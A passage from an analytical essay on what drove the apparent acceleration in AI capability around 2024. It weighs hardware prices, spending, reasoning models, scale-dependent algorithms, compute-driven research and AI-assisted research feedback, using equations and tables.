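| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0.98 | 8 |
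| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 1.29 | 14 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 2.32 | 40 |

A model released in April 2024 after a 90-day training run must have used chips that were in place by early January. Average performance per dollar fell slightly during 2023 and began to rise quickly only in the second half of 2024, after the estimated break in capability and too late to affect the models released around that time.

The later speed-up is also too small, even ignoring its timing. Price-performance growth rose from 6% a year to roughly 100%, which multiplied its yearly growth factor by 1.9. In logs, that is about a third of the required change. To explain the whole capability break, γ would have to be about 0.53, more than twice the highest estimate from the LLaMA families.

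An average over all buyers could hide faster gains at the leading laboratories, many of which were replacing A100s with H100s. At early 2023 prices, the H100 delivered 27% more performance per dollar. A laboratory that also switched its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could get about 2.5 times as many operations per dollar. But this gain happens only once, and the break requires a factor of 7.4 every year. The chip series starts in 2023, so it can't rule out a hardware break in 2022. However, the supercomputer data go back to 2019, and the fastest growth in any version of the data is 51% a year.

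Hardware prices are therefore very unlikely to have caused the break. Dividing the 60x growth in effective compute by the usual 5x growth in training compute leaves 12x a year. That remainder is not enough to attribute the break to algorithms, because it also includes everything else that could raise measured capability, such as unrecorded training compute, longer answers, a change in γ and a change in what the benchmarks measure.

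### Higher spending

Higher spending fits the timing of the break better than cheaper hardware does. Purchases of computing power quadrupled between the first and last quarters of 2023, and higher spending accounts for all of the increase. Laboratories could have used those chips for models released in 2024.

The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the break, which would have required training compute to grow 37x a year. By November 2025, the largest runs would have been about 25 times bigger than the old trend implied. Epoch AI instead reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown at a single rate of 5x a year since 2020, and that growth in the computing power of chips sold slowed from about 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x since 2024. In a February 2026 *Data Insights* headline, Epoch AI reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled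 since GPT-4's release, or grown about 1.6x a year.

None of these figures suggests an acceleration large enough to explain the break. They don't rule out a smaller contribution, because the companies behind recent capability records seldom disclose their training compute. If the true growth rate of training compute had risen from 5x to 10x a year, the increase would explain about a third of the break, measured in logs, and outside estimates might miss part of that increase.

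### Using compute differently

Laboratories also changed what they used compute for. Epoch AI notes that, over the same few months of 2024, models began to use more compute on each answer and to write out intermediate reasoning, and developers relied more heavily on reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results). Since these related changes came together, researchers can't use the date of the break to work out how much each contributed.

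The capability equation so far counts gains from compute used on answers as algorithmic progress. Giving that compute its own term yields:

K = constant + γ(c + a) + ψi

Here i is the log of compute used per answer and ψ is the capability gained from each tenfold increase in that compute. If compute per answer grew tenfold each year and ψ were 3 ECI points, that growth would explain 3 of the roughly 8 points a year by which Ho and colleagues estimate the slope rose. It would add to the slope only as long as compute per answer kept growing.

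Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because laboratories began scaling it from a low base. Suppose a laboratory spends 1% as much compute on it as on pre-training, then increases that amount tenfold each year while keeping pre-training constant. Total training compute rises by only 9% in the first year and 82% in the second, but grows 5.5-fold in the third. The early gains require little extra compute, so they look like better algorithms in any regression on total compute, but continuing them soon requires much more spending.

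If this explains the break, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. There is little sign of a slowdown yet. Epoch AI describes the ECI frontier as rising in a straight line since September 2024. Developers may not have reached the expensive stage, or they may have found other inexpensive methods to scale.

It isn't clear whether to credit such gains to algorithms or to spending, because the laboratory needed both a working training method and the compute to use it at scale. As with the SAT solvers, each factor's share depends on the order in which we add them.

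### Were reasoning models the cause?

Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. But "reasoning" refers to all three changes in how laboratories used compute, so a separate trend for these models does not isolate how much a new algorithm contributed.

Comparing individual models gives the clearest evidence that something other than training compute mattered. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, o1-mini, a small model and one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 2.16 at high reasoning effort. GPT-4.5, a much larger non-reasoning model that OpenAI released five months later, scored 2.09. More training compute can't plausibly explain o1-mini's lead, although more compute per answer could explain part of it.

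The estimated date is a problem for this account because the best-fitting break comes in April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The line may bend early to fit a jump in September, or other improvements may already have been speeding up progress. Three non-reasoning models offer some support for the second explanation. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 in June 2024 and GPT-4.5 2.09 in February 2025, so the pace rose from about 0.17 to 0.4 units a year. But three models are weak evidence of a trend, and GPT-4.5's unusually large training run may explain the faster second period.

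Ho and colleagues also extended the capability trend from the start of September 2024. The forecast fell only slightly short of what models achieved over the next year. Reasoning models may therefore have continued an acceleration that had already begun. If so, their success would not fully explain the break.

### A higher return to compute

A rise in γ could explain the break without faster growth in effective compute. To explain the whole break, γ would have had to almost double, from 0.168 to 0.33. This could happen if new training methods helped large models more than small ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the compute needed for a given capability might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they lack the data to test this in detail.

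The available estimates suggest that γ fell rather than rose. It was lower for LLaMA 3.1 than for the two earlier LLaMA families, and Mertens and colleagues found a lower return for larger training runs than for smaller ones. If γ had fallen from 0.168 to 0.12 at the break, effective compute would have had to grow more than 300x a year afterwards, compared with 60x if γ had stayed constant.

Neither estimate includes reasoning models, so a rise in γ remains possible. A developer could test for it by applying one reasoning recipe to models of several sizes and comparing the slope of capability against log compute with the slope for an older recipe. Every model should use the same compute per answer, because a larger model that also writes longer answers would make the return to training compute look too high.

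### A change in what the benchmarks measure

The acceleration might also come partly from newer benchmarks that stretch the top of the capability scale. This stretching would explain the whole break only if a given improvement in true capability raised measured capability 1.96 times as much after April 2024 as before.

The choice of benchmarks could have a similar effect. The ECI method uses each benchmark's average score, so it can't detect when two benchmarks contain much the same questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would almost double its weight. Adding several similar tests of coding or mathematics likewise gives those skills more weight in the index. If laboratories are also training models on those skills, the index speeds up even when progress on other skills doesn't.

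A single capability score appears to hide differences in what models are good at. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Ho and colleagues' statistical model predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests how well models interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Replacing some image tests with coding tests would therefore raise the capability scores of Claude models relative to Gemini models, even if the models themselves stayed the same.

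Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2. This fits the measurement explanation, because the index uses a single benchmark, with no join between old and new tests. It also fits a real acceleration limited to tasks that laboratories had trained for. The mathematics index did speed up, but it combines several benchmarks, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

More frequent releases seem less likely to be the cause. When companies release small improvements more often, a best-so-far series can rise earlier even if the underlying technology improves at the same rate. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions when it repeated its analysis using only the main numbered releases from three companies, and again after drawing straight lines between successive records.

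A more direct check would test models from both sides of the break on a fixed set of tasks written before 2024, with enough hard tasks to keep scores from nearing the maximum. If the acceleration disappeared, the new benchmarks would be the likely cause. If it remained only in coding and mathematics, progress in those fields would have sped up, but a general capability index would overstate how widespread the speedup was.

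### Chip prices as a natural experiment

A hardware price change that affected laboratories' compute but not their algorithms would be the kind of instrument Whitfill suggests, and could help estimate γ.

The shift to Nvidia's Blackwell chips made computing much cheaper from late 2024, but spending growth slowed at the same time. Epoch AI's figures imply that spending rose 2.5x and performance per dollar 1.4x from the fourth quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2024. Over the following year, spending rose 1.6x and performance per dollar 1.8x. Total computing power bought therefore grew 3.6x in the first year and 2.8x in the second. Because total compute did not grow faster, this episode can't show what faster compute growth would do to capability.

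A shortage that raised prices would provide a different test. In another headline from March 2026, Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than processors, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. This memory supplies data to the processor, and packaging joins the two. Such a bottleneck could raise chip prices or rental rates without changing training algorithms.

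Epoch AI's price series can't show whether that happened because it uses one fixed price for most chips, leaves out rental and spot prices, and stops at the end of 2025. An analyst would need monthly contract and rental prices, including memory prices, through 2026.

Even with those data, the shortage might not be a valid natural experiment. If success with AI models increased demand for chips and caused the shortage, better algorithms helped raise prices. Prices and capability would rise together, and a simple comparison could make it look as if expensive hardware was good for progress. An accident at a memory factory would be a better source of variation, because it would reduce supply for reasons unrelated to AI.

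The effect might also be too small to detect. If chip prices rose 30% and laboratories kept their budgets fixed, they would buy 23% less compute. That would lower capability by about 1 ECI point if γ is 9.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. If prices doubled, capability would fall by 2.8 points. The 90% interval for the highest score in the September 2026 table extends about 3 points on either side. Higher prices would also affect only part of the compute laboratories use, because they already own many chips or rent them under long contracts.

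Any rise in chip prices in late 2025 or 2026 cannot yet serve as a test, because models are released some time after the chips are bought and many of the affected models would appear only in late 2026 or 2027. Comparing laboratories might eventually help. If Nvidia raised its profit margin, its customers would pay more for chips, while Google, which designs its own, would mostly avoid the increase. A memory shortage would be less useful for this comparison if it raised the cost of both companies' chips.

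## When compute growth itself produces algorithmic progress

Estimating γ from chip prices assumes that extra compute doesn't improve algorithms, which is doubtful for two reasons. Some methods save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs, so a laboratory that scales up gains efficiency without discovering anything new. Laboratories also need compute to test ideas, so one with more chips may discover more. Either way, part of the growth that the accounting identity assigns to algorithms depends on compute growth.

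### Methods that save more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues describe the advantage of a new training method as a function of scale. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f(C), f(C) is the advantage at that scale. Earlier estimates mostly treated it as a constant.

For many innovations, the efficiency gain stays roughly constant as compute grows. Researchers took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A modern way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function (the rule for how strongly each artificial neuron responds) made it 1.17 times as efficient. Such gains overlap, so multiplying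 the separate effects of four components predicted a combined gain of 3.55x, but the measured gain was 1.33x.

By contrast, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) grew with compute. LSTMs were a leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, then fitted a power law to the best results of each. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Both figures are losses after subtracting 1.9, the amount the team assumes no model can avoid. The fitted exponents, 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, imply that the advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

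Developers also changed how they divide compute between model size and training text. The 2020 Kaplan scaling rule put most of any extra compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla rule increases both in equal proportion, and the gain from switching to it is greater for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the two rules. They then combined it with their own measurements to estimate the total gain at 2023 compute levels.

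| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes treated as the same at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the estimated gain. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, where the largest transformer used on the order of 10^17 FLOP (at six operations per parameter per token), about 100,000 times less than the target. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 485x to 35,860x. The scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so their majority share is more certain than the 88% figure. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning of LSTMs might close some of the gap.

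The scale-dependent share could also be too low. The third row includes a constant 2x gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to two other studies that found larger gains from this design, 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20x at 10^20 FLOP in the other. In both, the gain grew with compute.

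### Progress compared with what?

When an algorithm's efficiency advantage depends on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year but never changes the method. The developer's efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at 2x relative to ordinary transformers.

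The capability equation shows why both answers fit the same data. Let the new method's advantage over the reference be a = a₀ + q·c, where q is the advantage gained with each order of magnitude of compute. Then:

K = constant + γ(c + a₀ + q·c) = constant + γ(1 + q)·c

An analyst can correctly describe this either as algorithms that keep improving, with a return to compute of γ, or as algorithms that stay the same, with a return of γ(1 + q) for the new method. For transformers compared with LSTMs, the fitted exponents imply a q between 0.3 and 0.4. An analyst who uses LSTMs as the reference would therefore attribute to algorithms about a quarter of the gain from scaling up transformers.

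Existing estimates use different descriptions. The 2024 scaling law of Ho and colleagues used one set of exponents for old and new designs, so a growing advantage for transformers would look like progress over time. Their 2025 estimates took the return to compute from LLaMA models, which are all transformers, so that return already includes the transformer's advantage at scale. A recent reference is more useful for forecasting, because an old one can show rapid progress even without new inventions.

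Scale also affects whether algorithms or hardware improved faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic gains at 10^16 FLOP could be only about 20x, compared with the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years. At frontier scale, the algorithmic gain is in the thousands. Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of their paper to compare gains from 2017 to 2025. The gain is 21,400x (about 3.5x a year) with compute growing as it did, and 155x (about 1.9x a year) if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

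Some algorithmic gains do not require scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two sizes and found that methods they classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x. Methods they classed as compute-dependent did worse than the baseline at the smaller size and only about matched it at the larger. Both sizes were far from the frontier, so the experiment does not show how much of frontier progress scale-free gains explain.

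Steven Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and objects to quoting a single rate of algorithmic progress. Apart from the transformer itself, he puts gains in the core learning method at probably less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. Tuning software to particular chips can save a lot of compute, but the savings are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Better data has a different effect on each benchmark. Other changes, such as training on human feedback, let models do new things and have no natural measure in units of compute.

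Byrnes also warns about counting the same gain as both hardware and algorithms. In one example, a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips are harder to connect, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an analyst who counts the operations performed has already included that gain in compute.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a program that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that this 600-fold fall could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning methods, 2.5x from software tuning and 8x from better data, which would make hardware 28% of the log decline. Byrnes says that he is not an expert and did not check this split in detail, so his rates are best treated as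 informed guesses. The warning about double counting is valid whatever the true rates are.

### Research that runs on compute

Even if every method gave the same gain at every scale, compute could still speed up algorithmic progress by paying for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues build their forecast of time horizons on this idea. They write the horizon Y as a function of effective compute, Y = F(A·C), where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Algorithms then improve according to an equation from the economics of innovation:

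dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. Here λ measures how strongly research output responds to it, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth of E must equal β times the growth of A. In the steady state:

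growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, algorithms would improve about 4.6x a year if experimental compute grew 5x a year, but only 1.9x if it grew 2x.

If training and experimental compute grow together, the log of the horizon grows γ(1 + λ/β) times as fast as log compute, with γ now measured on the time-horizon scale. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

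The researchers tested part of the model by comparing language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If γ is constant, log horizon is linear in log compute, with the same slope in each family. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after adjusting for how each language model divided its compute between size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

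The test covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does. The relation also levelled off somewhat at the top, and a curved version fitted slightly better. The most important limit is that the test concerns only γ. It provides no evidence that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, because a model in which algorithms improve for unrelated reasons could also pass.

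Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. In their model, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old pace. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The predicted slowdown hasn't started, so the horizons measured so far can't test it, but they have grown faster than the trend used in the forecast. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are 1.3 doublings apart. That increase would take nine months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, but Anthropic released the models less than three months apart. Two models are weak evidence, but METR's earlier estimate that the doubling time had fallen to four months also suggests an acceleration.

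Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. If the time horizon really does now double every four months, it grows 8x a year, and compute would have to grow about as fast to stay proportional. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 3.3x a year for AI chips overall. A leading laboratory's compute could grow faster than the industry's, but the gap is large enough to make strict proportionality hard to maintain. The new training methods behind reasoning models may explain some of the gap.

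### What the long-run slope measures

In the steady state of this research model, log algorithmic efficiency rises by λ/β for each order of magnitude of compute. Substituting that into the capability equation gives:

K = constant + γ(1 + λ/β)·c

Capability and compute are therefore cointegrated without a linear time trend. An early discovery raises efficiency only temporarily, because it leaves fewer ideas to find. A permanent change in research productivity, however, would break the relation.

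Gaps from the long-run relation close faster when compute grows faster. Near the steady state, the half-life of a gap in years is ln 2 divided by the product of λ and the annual growth in log compute. With λ at 1 and compute growing 5x a year, half of a gap closes in about five months. At 1.5x a year, it takes 20 months, so cointegration would be harder to detect if compute growth slowed.

At the growth rates of the ECI and training compute used earlier, the long-run slope is 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. If we treat this slope as γ, algorithms contributed nothing. In the research model, the same slope is compatible with a γ of 12 and algorithms improving 3x a year, if λ/β is about two-thirds.

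The table uses these values to compare the research model with one in which algorithms improve on their own. The entries are capability growth in ECI points a year, after any adjustment is complete.

| Scenario | Compute drives algorithms | Algorithms improve independently |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 14 | 14 |
| Growth of training and experimental compute halves | 7 | 9.8 |
| Compute stops growing | 0 | 5.6 |
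| Algorithms stand still, compute growth continues | 8.4 | 8.4 |

A slope of 20 correctly predicts the effect of a compute slowdown if the research model is right. For the question in the last row, however, it predicts 14 points instead of the correct 8.4. Answering that question requires γ, which the long-run regression can't separate from λ/β.

With spending unchanged, cheaper hardware directly contributes about 2.1 points a year, or 15% of capability growth. Including the extra experiments that cheaper chips make possible raises its contribution to 3.5 points, or 25%.

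The two models fit the data equally well as long as compute grows steadily, but a slowdown would eventually distinguish them. If compute growth halved, both models predict that capability growth would initially drop from 14 to 9.8 points a year. In the research model, capability growth would then keep falling towards 7 as laboratories felt the effect of running fewer experiments. An analyst who looked only at the first few months would miss most of this indirect effect.

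### Research by people and by AI

The main objection to the research model is that it omits researchers, who also produce ideas. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers as a second input and give them about two-thirds of the weight, which lowers the long-run slope from γ × 1.95 to γ × 1.31. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, they estimate that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grow 2x to 3x a year. With staff growing 2.5x and compute 5x, the same formula gives a reduction of about 39%.

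Adding researchers also weakens the case for cointegration. If hiring has its own stochastic trend, capability and compute alone would no longer have a stable relation, and the analyst would also need data on research staff. It is also unclear how easily people can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate this from relative prices as inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs, which suggests that experiments are hard to replace.

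The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, suggests how much people can achieve without larger models. The Decoder reports that contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 successive steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, which implies roughly 5,600 hours in total. Much of that time went into ideas that failed, and METR considers the estimate very uncertain. AI agents had made only small contributions.

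If AI systems become good researchers, capability itself becomes an input to algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues study whether this could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay constant. They measure the strength of the feedback by multiplying three responses:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, estimated by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort
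- how much research effort increases when AI systems become more capable
- how much capability increases when algorithms become more efficient

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the feedback adds to growth but can't sustain it alone. They calculate that the product reaches 1 when one extra ECI point raises research productivity by 15%. They roughly estimate a 9% gain per point for the period since coding agents appeared, which implies a product of about 0.6.

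Feedback of that strength would also increase the long-run slope. Call the product ℓ and suppose, for simplicity, that experimental compute is the only other research input and grows with training compute. If r is the return to research effort, the relation becomes:

K = constant + γ(1 + r)/(1 − ℓ) · c

When ℓ is 0.6, the slope is 2.5 times as large as it would be without the feedback. If ℓ rises over time, the slope rises too, and a test that assumes a constant slope could wrongly reject cointegration. If ℓ is 1 or more, there is no stable long-run relation.

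The value of 0.6 is very uncertain. Cunningham and Whitfill, in a research note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say that the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. The calculation also depends on γ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to the equivalent of 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, well above the 7 to 11 points from the LLaMA families. Setting γ to 10 and changing nothing else would raise the threshold from 15% to about 22%. A γ of 15 also fits poorly with most of the rates of algorithmic progress they collect, which run from 3x to 10x a year. At the current ECI trend, it implies a rate of only about 1.7x.

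AI may also help with some parts of research much more than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples, because observers often say that agents find only the low-hanging fruit. If two necessary steps each use half of a training run's compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other step. In a capability series, this would look like a temporary acceleration, which a break test could mistake for a lasting change in slope.

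### Better algorithms and higher spending

Algorithmic progress also affects compute growth. After DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, many commentators expected demand for chips to fall. An essay published by Epoch AI argues that demand would rise instead. Better algorithms let a large training run achieve higher performance, which makes the run a better investment. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers may use them in place of other things, including human labour.

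Spending could still fall if customers had little use for additional AI. The essay cites US spending on computers, which rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 as computing became cheaper, then declined as a share of the economy even though prices kept falling. Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. That rules out the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that they caused the increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the laboratories' funding depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue.

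The larger this feedback is, the more the accounting identity understates the total effect of algorithms. If a tenfold improvement in algorithms led laboratories to double their spending, each order of magnitude of algorithmic progress would bring another 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute. In the example with γ at 12, algorithms directly add 5.6 points a year, and the extra spending would raise their total effect to 7.3. In the identity, the additional 1.7 points would appear as a contribution from spending.

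Total effects therefore don't have to add up to 100%. In the research model, stopping compute growth would eventually remove all 14 points of yearly progress. Stopping algorithmic progress would remove 7.3, because laboratories would also spend less. These effects add up to more than 14 points because some of the progress depends on both compute growth and algorithmic progress.
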